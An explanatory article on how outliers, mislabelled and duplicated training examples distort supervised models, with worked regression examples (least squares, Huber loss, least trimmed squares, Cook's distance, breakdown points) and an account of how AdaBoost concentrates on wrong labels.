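# How outliers and errors in training data make supervised models fail after deployment

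## What supervised training assumes about its data

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that each pair an input with an answer, then predicts the answers for new inputs. The input may be an email and the answer "spam" or "not spam", or the input may be a list of facts about a house and the answer its price. The task is called regression when the answer is a number and classification when it is one of a fixed set of classes. In classification, the answer is usually called a label. Supervised learning is used to build spam filters, credit scores and programs that read X-rays, and it makes up a good part of the training of language models.

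The labels in training data come from people, instruments, or administrative records. Some are wrong, and others are correct but so unusual that they look wrong. Ordinary training has no step that distinguishes between the two, and the effects can remain in a deployed model long after people have forgotten the data.

### How a model is made

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, explain the procedure with a detector in which electrons and protons leave traces of energy. Each example consists of the sensor readings x and a label y, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and it turns the readings into a prediction f(x). A loss function L sets the penalty for predicting f(x) when the recorded answer is y; in the detector example the penalty is the squared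 difference between them. Training means finding the parameters that make the average penalty over all n training examples as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Training lowers the average loss on the training examples in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how the average would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this scheme by its usual name, empirical risk minimisation, where "empirical" means that the average is taken over the available sample. The user wants a low average loss over all the cases the model will meet, so once training has succeeded, the remaining concern is the gap between the two averages.

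The formula treats every recorded answer as correct and gives it the same weight, 1/n, whether a specialist checked it twice or a clerk mistyped it. An incorrect answer therefore lowers the penalty for a wrong prediction for that input and raises the penalty for the right one.

Examples with equal weight can still have unequal influence on the model, depending on the loss. With squared error, a miss twice as large adds four times as much to the loss. Suppose a model that predicts the same price for every house is trained on 999 houses worth $300,000 each and one wrongly recorded at $987 million. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean, about $1.29 million, which is more than four times the value of each of the 999 other houses. The prediction that minimises the average absolute error is the median, which stays at $300,000. Duarte and colleagues describe the squared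 error as "very sensitive to outliers" and offer the absolute error as an alternative, though it is harder to minimise because its slope jumps where the error passes through zero.

Classification is similar. A common penalty is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so a wrong label produces the largest penalty when the model gives the correct label a high probability.

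### Kinds of bad example

The $987 million house is a real record from the 2019 tax rolls of Wasatch County, Utah. The house was worth $302,000. The Washington Examiner's *The $1M typo* reports that the county assessor attributed the error to a staff member dropping a phone on a keyboard, while Wasatch County's *Tax Error Information* (2020) attributes it to an entry error after a transfer between two databases. Nobody was training a model on the roll, but the county's formula for tax rates treated the entry as correct, as a loss function would, and produced rates that were too low. The average bill fell by $194, and the school district alone had a shortfall of nearly $4.4 million. The entry is an extreme answer, an error in the quantity that a model would have to predict.

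Extreme inputs are errors in the values the model predicts from. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* examined primary care records from Alberta in which women's weights ranged from 1.8 to 477 kg. Some of the low values may come from a misplaced decimal point (10 for 100), and others from someone typing a height in metres into the weight field. In regression, an example with an extreme input can pull the fitted line towards itself far more strongly than an ordinary example can. Statisticians call this property leverage. Some inputs are extreme only in combination. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives the examples of a newborn 1 m long and an adult who weighs 200 g. A range check on each column would miss both if the hospital treats patients of all ages.

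Wrong labels in classification are harder to spot, because a wrong class is still one of the permitted classes. A tired annotator who labels a picture of an oak "maple" (the mislabelled oak is from Google's *Numerical data*) produces random label noise, an error that occurs by chance, regardless of the picture. The noise is symmetric if every wrong class is equally likely, but it is often asymmetric. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) points out that people confuse lions with leopards but hardly ever with trees. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) counts both kinds as cases in which all examples of a class are equally likely to be mislabelled.

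Systematic label error follows a pattern in the inputs. If annotators mistake only big yellowish cats for lions and never black ones, colour and size predict the mistake, and a model can learn it. The purest case is a wrong rule in the labelling instructions. Suppose annotators for a spam filter are told to label any message with an invoice attached as spam. If they follow the rule perfectly, they will mislabel every genuine invoice, and a model that does the same will have a lower average loss on these labels than one that classifies those messages correctly. Google lists "consistent misclassifications or mislabeling" among the common faults of crowd-sourced data, along with incorrect unit conversions.

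Many real labeling errors fall between random slips, such as a tired annotator's misclick, and systematic errors, such as those caused by a wrong labeling rule. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. The paper assumes that, for every image, the chance of missing a disease that is present and the chance of recording one that is absent add up to less than 1. Under that condition, a positive label is still more likely for a sick patient than for a healthy one with the same image quality. If the sum exceeds 1, a positive label is more likely for the healthy patient. Research turned to errors that depend on the input late. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most existing algorithms dealt with errors that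 do not.

Duplicate records change the weighting of the data even when they contain no errors. If a server uploads the same logs twice, each event in them has a weight of 2/n in the average instead of 1/n, and any error in them also counts twice. *Is it time to stop sweeping data cleaning under the carpet?*, a paper on growth records, calls duplication a well-documented problem of electronic databases and notes that few cleaning methods for such records address it.

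Finally, somebody may plant mislabelled examples on purpose. A spammer with a few hundred mail accounts could send himself advertisements and mark each one "not spam", hoping the provider will train its next filter on those reports. The average loss gives his reports the same weight as anybody else's. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) models each labeller's errors separately, which, unlike using a single error rate for the whole data set, allows for a labeller who errs deliberately.

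An outlier is an example far from the bulk of the data, and it may be correct. MIT's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution Shift* give two examples, a false reading from a damaged air quality sensor and an albino animal among ordinary ones. The albino is a rare but correct case, and removing it leaves the model with less information about the world. The notes therefore advise against discarding outliers blindly and suggest having an expert look at them. In a health screening of older adults in Vietnam, described in *Challenges and Opportunities in Digital Screening for Hypertension and Diabetes*, 71 of 6,704 recorded weights and 204 of 6,704 recorded heights were outliers. The researchers checked them one by one, found most of them plausible, and suspected a recording error in 5 cases.

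A correct rare example can be more useful for training than an ordinary one. In regression, according to *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017), an example whose inputs are far from the others improves the fit if its output follows the trend in the rest of the data, and damages the fit if it doesn't. Distance from the other examples therefore isn't enough alone to show whether an example is correct. Typical examples can also contain errors, as when a typical picture of an oak has the wrong label.

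### Where wrong labels come from

Much of the work on label noise starts from an error rate and takes no interest in the people who made the errors. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the people. They treat a label as survey researchers treat an answer in an interview, as a measurement that can miss its object, and they write the error as a sum:

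$$\text{error} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here β describes the item j, ρ the annotator i, and σ the particular occasion t. β covers ambiguity in the item. In "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk, so even the most careful annotator may get it wrong. ρ covers an annotator's tendencies. For example, someone without medical knowledge may repeatedly mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. σ covers lapses, as when someone knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but clicks "false" once because they are tired or distracted.

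Only the lapses closely resemble random noise. Ambiguity and tendencies recur, so they can leave a pattern in the data that a model could learn.

To see whether the parts show up in practice, Chew and colleagues analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, which from the model's baseline means that the chance of error rises about sixfold, from roughly 6% to roughly 35%. Part of this association is built into the definitions, because an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and a label counted as wrong if it differed from the consensus. The evidence for lapses is weaker still, because the two "trials" for each label are one label scored in two ways. The second score includes the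 annotator's own judgement, two months later, of the explanation given at the time.

The same data also showed that part of what had looked like labeling error was disagreement that each side could defend. When the analysis counted a label as an error only if the annotators later rejected their own explanation for it, the differences between items almost disappeared and the differences between annotators became large. Four annotators and one task cannot show how common this is. Whether a remark is offensive may have several right answers, unlike whether a tree is an oak or a maple, but the average loss treats the recorded label as correct in either case.

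Having more people check the labels reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. In a project that sorted scientific articles for a review of animal studies, two people screened each record independently and a third settled their disagreements. *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review* reports that about 1% of the training set still contained errors. Because only 13.2% of the 5,749 records belonged in the review, even that small share mattered, and correcting it improved the model. The team thought one possible reason for the errors was that the review's scope was too broad for reviewers to be sure what belonged in it.

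### What a test score takes for granted

A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, so developers keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished model on them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Google's *Datasets*, part of an online course, recommends a third portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of a model, because every choice developers make by looking at a set of examples fits the model a little more closely to the peculiarities of that set. After testing, developers deploy the model for live use, where it receives inputs without recorded answers and people act on its predictions.

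A test score shows how well a model will do in live use only if the test labels are right. The score measures agreement with the recorded labels (measured accuracy), but the user cares about agreement with the correct answers (true accuracy). The same people and instructions usually produce both the training and test labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Chance errors of this kind make a score less precise, but an error that the training and test labels share, like the rule about invoices, can raise it.

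Relying on the score also assumes that the test cases resemble those in live use. MIT gives the example of a self-driving car trained on the sunny streets of San Francisco and then deployed in snowy Boston. This difference is called distribution shift. Duarte and colleagues note that unrepresentative training data may produce a worse classifier, but a representative test set will show how much worse, whereas unrepresentative test data make the reported performance itself wrong.

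Duplicates shared by the training and test data can also make a test unreliable. Google describes a spam filter with 99% precision on both, meaning that 99% of the emails it flagged were labeled spam. Many of the test emails were copies of training emails, so the test partly measured the model on examples it had already learned from.

This raises three questions. The first is why a few bad examples greatly change the results of some learning methods and hardly affect others. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by a method's breakdown point, the smallest share of bad examples that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the right value. The second is how a model can fit its training data well, sometimes perfectly, and still fail in use. The third is which failures developers can catch by inspecting the data, which by holding out a test set, and which by monitoring the model after deployment.

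## How one outlier can move a regression model

One mistyped price changed the average price of a thousand houses by almost a million dollars. A regression model makes all its predictions with the same parameters, so one bad example can also change the predictions for inputs far from its own. A dataset of five points is enough to show this effect.

Suppose a training set has the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each answer equals its input, so every point lies on the line y = x. The model is a line, ŷ = a + bx, where ŷ is the prediction for input x, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Least squares, the usual way to fit such a line, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of squared residuals. A residual, r = y − ŷ, is the recorded answer minus the prediction. On the five correct points, least squares finds y = x exactly.

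If a clerk types the last answer as 50, so that (5, 5) becomes (5, 50), least squares gives a slope of 10 and an intercept of −18. The line then predicts −8 for an input of 1, even though the record for that input is correct. If the clerk instead types the last input as 50, so that (5, 5) becomes (50, 5), the slope is 0.055 and the intercept is 2.34, and the line predicts 3.4 for an input of 20. Some remedies that completely remove the effect of the wrong answer do not reduce the effect of the wrong input.

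### How hard a residual pulls

The derivative of a loss with respect to the residual shows how hard an example pulls on the line. For the squared loss r² the derivative is 2r, so the pull grows in proportion to the residual and has no upper limit. The least squares line lies where the pulls cancel, both as they stand and weighted by the inputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i r_i = 0$$

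With the answer 50 in the data, the residuals from y = x are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 45. No negative residual offsets the 45, so least squares moves the line away from three of the four correct points until the residuals balance at 9, 0, −9, −18 and 18. This lowers the sum of squared residuals from 2,025 to 810. The slope in this example equals one fifth of the last recorded answer, so mistyping that answer as 5,000,000 would produce a slope of 1,000,000.

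The absolute loss |r| has a derivative of +1 or −1 for any nonzero residual, however large. At zero the loss has a kink, and an example there can exert any pull between −1 and +1. The four correct points can therefore balance the pull of the fifth and keep the fitted line at y = x, whether the fifth point's answer is 50 or 5,000,000.

The absolute loss costs precision when the data are clean. If the noise in the answers follows the normal distribution, a median needs about 57% more observations than a mean to be equally precise, and the same figure holds for the two ways of fitting a line. Peter Huber looked for a compromise. The estimators in Huber (1964), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, lie between the mean and the median, and he showed in what sense they are the most robust choice for normal data with some contamination. The loss that now carries his name is quadratic for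 small residuals and linear for large ones:

$$\rho_k(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le k \\ k|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & \text{if } |r| > k \end{cases}$$

The pull equals r up to the threshold k and stays at k beyond it. Huber later applied the idea to regression. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) gives the usual threshold as around 1.5 times the typical residual. With a threshold of 1.5 in the units of y, the Huber fit to the data with (5, 50) has a slope of 1.75 and an intercept of −1.5. This line is much closer to y = x than the least-squares line, but not as close as the absolute-loss line. The Huber line, too, does not move if the 50 becomes 5,000,000.

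Frank Hampel gave this kind of comparison a general form in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which treats the effect of contamination as the first derivative of an estimator. Let F be the distribution of the data, T(F) the estimate that it yields, and δ_z a distribution with all its weight on a single example z. The influence function is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\delta_z\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

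It measures how fast the estimate moves as a tiny share ε of examples at z enters the data. For a mean μ the influence function is z − μ, which has no limit. For a median m it is sign(z − m)/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the data at the median, so a value far above the median has no more influence than one just above it. For least squares regression, with an example z = (x, y), it is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = A^{-1}x\,(y - x^{\top}\beta), \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$$

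where β holds the coefficients and x holds the inputs, plus a 1 for the intercept. (Researchers later adapted the same derivative to trained neural networks.) The formula multiplies the residual by the input. The absolute and Huber losses put a bounded function in place of the residual, but the factor x remains, and it can be as large as a typing error makes it.

### Leverage and Cook's distance

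Leverage is the statistician's measure of that exposure. For a line with one input, example i has the leverage

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_{j}(x_j - \bar{x})^2}$$

where x̄ is the mean input. With several inputs the formula becomes h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, where the rows of X are the examples. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of coefficients, which is 2 for a line. It depends only on the inputs. Its practical meaning is simple: if the recorded answer of example i rises by one unit, the fitted value at that example rises by h_i.

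The point (5, 50) has a leverage of 0.6 because its input is ordinary. Raising its answer from 5 to 50 lifted the line at that input by 0.6 × 45 = 27, from 5 to 32. The point (50, 5) has a leverage of 0.998, so the line must pass almost through it wherever the other four points are. Its residual is about −0.1, the smallest of the five, so someone checking for errors in order of residual size, largest first, would look at it last. A common rule flags points with more than twice the average leverage. That threshold is 0.8 here, so the rule catches (50, 5) but misses (5, 50).

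A correct record at (50, 50) would have the same leverage of 0.998 and would confirm the line y = x over a much wider range. Cook's distance, which the statistician Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, therefore combines leverage with the residual. It compares the predictions for all n examples before and after deleting example i:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_{j}\big(\hat{y}_j - \hat{y}_{j(i)}\big)^2}{p\,s^2} = \frac{r_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

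Here ŷ_{j(i)} is the prediction for example j when the model is refitted without example i, p is the number of coefficients, and s² is the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. The second form needs no refitting. The denominator of its last factor approaches zero as the leverage approaches 1, which is why a tiny residual can be a warning sign.

In the data with (5, 50), the bad point and the correct point (4, 4) both have residuals of size 18, so you can't tell them apart by residual size alone. Cook's distance is 2.25 for the bad point and 0.37 for (4, 4). In the data with (50, 5), it is about 677 for the bad point and at most 0.32 for any other point. A common guideline is to examine any example with a distance above 1, which would catch both errors.

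If a faulty upload duplicated the wrong input (50, 5), giving the data six rows, Cook's distance would miss it. Deleting either copy would leave the other in place, so the line would hardly move. Cook's distance for each copy would fall from 677 to about 0.002, the lowest value in the data, while the correct point (1, 1) would have the highest, at 0.43. Statisticians call this masking, and it can affect any diagnostic that deletes one example at a time.

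Cook (1986) doubted that the influence function was a natural foundation for such diagnostics, although both describe what an example does to a fit. He wrote that the influence function had helped statisticians design robust estimators, but that it relies on a functional of the true distribution and "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnosing a given data set. An analyst with five records wants to know how those particular records affected the fit.

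### When an estimate breaks down

The influence function describes a vanishingly small share of bad examples. The breakdown point covers the other extreme, the smallest share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel gave a version for infinitely large samples in 1971, and Rousseeuw uses a later one by Donoho and Huber that applies to a given data set X of n examples:

$$\varepsilon^*(T, X) = \min\left\{\frac{m}{n} : \sup_{X'}\lVert T(X') - T(X)\rVert = \infty\right\}$$

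X′ is any data set made by replacing m of the original examples with arbitrary inputs and answers.

Least squares has a breakdown point of 1/n, since a single bad example can move the fitted line arbitrarily far. Least absolute error has the same breakdown point in regression, even though the median, which minimizes absolute error for single numbers, has one of about 50%. With (50, 5) in the data, least absolute error gives a slope of 0.0625, hardly better than the 0.055 of least squares. The line y = x would have a total absolute error of 45, all at the bad point, while the line through (2, 2) and (50, 5) has a total of only 3.75. An error in both numbers of one record could produce almost any slope. With (1000, 1000000) as the last record, for example, least absolute error gives a slope of about 1,002.

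The Huber loss fails in the same way. It limits the influence of large residuals, but the bad point, (50, 5), has a small residual. No residual from the least squares line fitted to all five points exceeds 1.45, so with a threshold of 1.5 the Huber loss is quadratic for every point and gives the same line as least squares.

Statisticians responded by giving less weight to extreme inputs as well. Rousseeuw notes that these "generalised M-estimators" have a breakdown point of at most 1/(p + 1), where p is the number of coefficients. They can therefore tolerate at most a third of the examples being bad when fitting a line, and at most a tenth when fitting a model with nine coefficients. No method that treats the examples alike can tolerate more than about 50%, because a majority of bad examples could follow a trend of its own.

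Rousseeuw reached 50% by changing the sum instead of the loss. He remarked that the full name of least squares would be "least sum of squares", and that people had replaced the square with other functions without touching the sum. His least median of squares minimises the median squared residual. For a line, this amounts to finding the narrowest strip that covers half of the points. Least trimmed squares, which he describes in the same paper, keeps a sum but leaves out the largest terms:

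$$\min_{\beta} \sum_{i=1}^{h} (r^2)_{i:n}$$

The terms are the squared residuals, sorted from smallest to largest, and h is the number of examples to keep. With five points and h = 4, a program can drop each point in turn, fit a least squares line to the other four, and keep the line with the smallest sum. In both versions of the damaged data, dropping the bad point leaves four points exactly on y = x, so the sum is zero, and dropping any other point gives a larger sum.

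| Method | Wrong answer, (5, 50) | Wrong input, (50, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | slope 10, intercept −18 | slope 0.055, intercept 2.34 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1.5 | slope 1.75, intercept −1.5 | slope 0.055, intercept 2.34 |
| Least absolute error | slope 1, intercept 0 | slope 0.0625, intercept 1.875 |
| Least trimmed squares, dropping one point | slope 1, intercept 0 | slope 1, intercept 0 |

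The fit must drop at least as many points as there are bad ones. With the record (50, 5) duplicated, dropping one of the six points leaves a copy that tilts the line, while dropping two restores y = x. Keeping just over half of the examples gives the most protection, but the breakdown point of nearly 50% applies to large samples. For a line fitted to five points, it is 2/5. If two of the five records were bad and lay on a steep line through (3, 3), that line and y = x would each pass exactly through three points, and a fit that keeps three points could return either one.

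Rousseeuw tested the methods on 50 simulated points. Thirty lay close to the line y = x + 2, with inputs between 1 and 4, and the other twenty were outliers clustered around (7, 2). Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. The Huber fit and two generalised M-estimators gave practically the same line, while the least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. He chose 40% contamination to exceed the one-third limit of the generalised M-estimators, so the result illustrates the theory and doesn't show how often real data are this bad. He defended such high shares by citing ancient astronomical observations and "certain sloppy medical data sets".

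His other example is closer to ordinary practice. He fitted a model with six coefficients to 20 measurements of wood, after replacing four of the records with outliers too mild to spot by eye. The least squares residuals looked unremarkable except for one, which belonged to a good observation. The residuals from the least median of squares revealed all four outliers.

### What trimming costs

One drawback of least trimmed squares is the amount of computation it takes. The exact fit is the least squares fit to whichever subset of h examples gives the smallest sum of squared residuals, and the number of subsets grows very quickly with the number of examples. There are about 120 trillion ways to choose 26 examples out of 50. Programs therefore start from many small random subsets and improve each one by repeatedly fitting a line and keeping the h examples with the smallest squared residuals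 for the next fit. The sum never rises from one round to the next, but the search may stop at a subset that isn't the best.

Robust fits are also less precise than least squares on clean data. The error of the least median of squares shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, while least squares needs four times as much. The error of least trimmed squares shrinks at the same rate as that of least squares, but it is much larger for the same sample size. Rousseeuw equates the precision of least trimmed squares on normally distributed data with that of a simpler estimator that ignores every residual beyond a cut-off. When the fit trims half the data, this implies an efficiency of about 7%, meaning that it needs 100 clean examples to match the precision least squares gets from about 7.

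Most of that loss is avoidable. Rousseeuw suggests estimating the typical residual from the robust fit, dropping the examples with residuals more than three or four times that size, and running ordinary least squares on the rest. A related method, which uses a single correction step, raises the efficiency above 95% for normally distributed data.

No formula in this chain can distinguish an error from a correct rare case. If the relation between input and answer really levelled off after 5, the record (50, 5) would be the only evidence of it, and least trimmed squares would discard it. Rousseeuw recommends running both a robust fit and a least squares fit, trusting least squares if they agree closely, and otherwise looking at the examples responsible for the difference. He also warned that a high breakdown point isn't enough to make a method good. He regarded it as closer to a necessary condition,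 since nobody can guarantee that a certain type of contamination will never occur.

### Damage that stays local

One bad example can shift predictions all along a fitted line because they all use the same two parameters. With (5, 50) in the data, four of the five predictions moved, by 9, 9, 18 and 27. Other models, such as regression trees, confine the effect to fewer predictions. A regression tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, by testing their inputs, such as whether a house has more than 100 square metres. For a new case, it usually predicts the mean answer of the training examples in the same leaf.

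If a leaf of a regression tree holds nineteen training values of 10 and one erroneous value of 1,000, its prediction rises from 10 to 59.5. As long as the tree's splits stay the same, the predictions of the other leaves don't change. This local damage is smaller in total than a shift in every prediction, but easier to overlook. If one in a hundred new cases reaches the leaf, the average absolute error over all cases rises by only about 0.5, even though each prediction in that leaf is nearly six times the correct value.

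But the outlier may also change the tree's questions, because the usual algorithm chooses them to reduce squared error, and separating the 1,000 from its neighbours reduces it a lot. If the algorithm allows leaves with a single example, it may give the bad record its own leaf, and the error will affect only new cases very similar to that record. A larger minimum leaf size prevents this and keeps the bad value in a leaf with good ones. Predicting the median of the leaf instead of the mean would give 10.

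### Regression with many inputs

A scatter plot would reveal either of the clerk's mistakes if the model had only one input, but nobody can plot data with hundreds of inputs. An example may also be extreme only in its combination of values, like the adult who weighs 200 g. Searching for the best subset would also take too long, so theorists have studied how well an algorithm can protect against outliers in a reasonable time.

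*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies a demanding version of the problem. The original examples follow a linear model with d normally distributed inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, but an adversary may replace a share ε of them with anything. The error is the typical distance between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's. The guarantees below leave out constants and logarithmic factors in the number of examples.

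| Approach | Examples needed | Computing time | Error | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d/ε² | exponential in the worst case | σε | ε below a constant |
| Slower efficient methods | d²/ε² | polynomial | σε log(1/ε) | ε below a constant |
| Fast method of Adil and colleagues | d/ε⁴ | nearly proportional to the size of the data | σ√(εκ) | εκ below a constant |

The condition number of the inputs, κ, is their variance in the direction where they vary most divided by their variance in the direction where they vary least. It is 1 for independent inputs on the same scale. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.98 it is 99, and the fast method's guarantee then covers a corruption rate of roughly 1%, though the exact rate depends on an unstated constant.

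The dependence on κ comes from how fast methods work. Many improve the coefficients step by step, using an outlier-resistant estimate of the average gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Bad examples still leave a small error in that estimate. In a direction where the inputs hardly vary, the true gradient is also small, so the error can exceed it and send the step the wrong way. Slower methods first estimate how the inputs vary together and rescale them to vary equally in all directions, but the known efficient ways to do this need far more examples, on the order of d² if ε is constant.

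The new guarantee isn't an obvious improvement for moderate numbers of inputs. Ignoring constants, d/ε⁴ is smaller than d²/ε² only if d exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 inputs at 1% corruption and 100 at 10%. Adil and colleagues also present evidence that the condition on εκ isn't just a weakness of current methods. Without it, efficient algorithms may need on the order of ε²d² examples, or dε²κ² if that is fewer, to do much better than a model that always predicts zero. Their argument covers algorithms that amount to low-degree polynomials of the data, which is a broad class but doesn't include every possible algorithm.

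Older methods have similar guarantees too. *RobustLDS*, a 2026 paper on learning systems that change over time, lists results for least trimmed squares and for the absolute loss with many inputs and adversarial corruption. Some of these results require every large enough subset of the examples to determine the coefficients well. A record like (50, 5) goes against the intent of that condition because that one example carries nearly all the information about the slope.

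The outlook changes if the inputs are reliable and only the answers may be wrong. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, compare the two situations for n examples with p independent, normally distributed inputs. If an adversary can corrupt inputs and answers, the best achievable error in the coefficients is of the order

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + \varepsilon\right)$$

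More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. When the inputs are clean, the absolute loss and the Huber loss reach about the same error in little computing time. This is consistent with their breakdown point of 1/n, which allows for wrong inputs of any size.

Clean inputs make an even smaller error possible in principle. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the ε in the formula can shrink to ε/√log(nε²/p + e), where e is the base of natural logarithms, so the error goes to zero as the data grow. For a single input, their method discards the examples with small inputs and applies the absolute loss to the rest. A wrong answer of a given size changes the slope less if the input is large, so high-leverage examples are the most useful when inputs are right, even though they do the most harm when inputs are wrong. The error shrinks slowly, and with a million examples and a tenth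 of the answers corrupted, the ε term falls by a factor of about three. With many inputs, the method is infeasible because it has to search every direction among them, and the researchers give evidence that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can beat σε.

Much depends on whether the errors follow the inputs. The floor of σε applies when the wrong answers may vary with the input in any way an adversary likes. If the disturbance in the answers is independent of the inputs, earlier work that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite puts the error at about

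$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{p}{n(1-\varepsilon)^2}}$$

which goes to zero as n grows, even if most of the answers are bad. With 90% of them corrupted, a hundred times as many examples make up for the damage. No comparable amount of extra data is known to help an efficient method when even a tenth of the answers are wrong in a way that depends on the input.

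## How wrong labels mislead classifiers

A few wrong labels can ruin a classifier, even though a wrong label in a two-class problem can only be the other class, while a mistyped price can be wrong by any amount. This happens because training compares each label with a score that has no upper limit, and common loss functions heavily penalise a confident score that disagrees with the label.

A two-class classifier usually computes a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. The margin of an example is its label times its score, m = y·f(x). Suppose a spam filter, with +1 for spam, gives a genuine email a score of −3. The margin is +3 if the email is labelled correctly and −3 if it is mislabelled as spam. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call a loss a margin loss if it depends on the label and score only through this product.

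The most natural margin loss counts errors, with a penalty of 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a positive one. This loss is flat almost everywhere, so its slope doesn't show which small changes to the classifier would reduce errors. If no linear classifier separates the training data, finding the one with the fewest errors is also NP-hard, as Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) note in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*. No known algorithm can therefore do it quickly in every case. Developers instead minimise a substitute loss with a useful slope. The size of the slope at an example's margin is the example's pull on its score.

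| Loss | Formula | Pull at m = −6 | Pull at m = −3 | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 403 | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute error | $1 - 1/(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |

With the exponential loss, an example at margin −3, whose label contradicts the model's prediction, has about 403 times as much influence on training as one at +3. With the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, the ratio is about 20. With the hinge loss, examples with margins above 1 have no influence, so only the example at −3 has any. With the absolute error, taken here between 1 and the probability the model gives the recorded label, the two examples have equal influence. Under this loss, influence is greatest at margin 0, where the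 model gives both classes equal probability, and a label that contradicts a very confident prediction has almost none.

The exponential, logistic and hinge losses are convex functions of the margin. Convexity makes a linear model easy to train, because the average loss has no suboptimal local minimum where training can get stuck. But it also means that the loss never becomes less steep as the margin becomes more negative, so a wrong label's influence on training stays the same or grows as the model contradicts it more confidently.

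### How AdaBoost comes to concentrate on wrong labels

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules, such as "the message contains the word *prize*". AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, minimises the exponential loss one rule at a time:

1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Find the rule with the smallest weighted error ε, which is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
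3. Give this rule a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by $e^{\alpha}$ and every other weight by $e^{-\alpha}$, rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The factors multiply from round to round, so each example's weight is proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the example's margin under the votes so far.

Suppose AdaBoost trains on 100 equally weighted examples, ten of them with flipped labels, and its first rule predicts the true class of all 100. The rule's weighted error is 0.10, because it disagrees with the ten wrong labels, and its vote is 1.10. Step 4 triples the weights of those ten examples and divides the other ninety by three. After rescaling, the ten mislabeled examples hold half of the total weight, 0.05 each against 0.0056 for a correctly labeled one. The first rule now has a weighted error of 50%,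 so the next rule must agree with some of the wrong labels to do better than chance.

Suppose the best second rule available agrees with five of the wrong labels but contradicts nine correct ones. Its weighted error is 0.30 and its vote is 0.42. The five wrong labels that both rules contradict now hold 42% of the weight, although they make up 5% of the data. The predictions are still all correct, because the first rule's vote of 1.10 outweighs the second rule's 0.42. A prediction changes to the wrong label once the later rules that agree with that label have votes totaling more than 1.10, and predictions for similar new inputs then change too.

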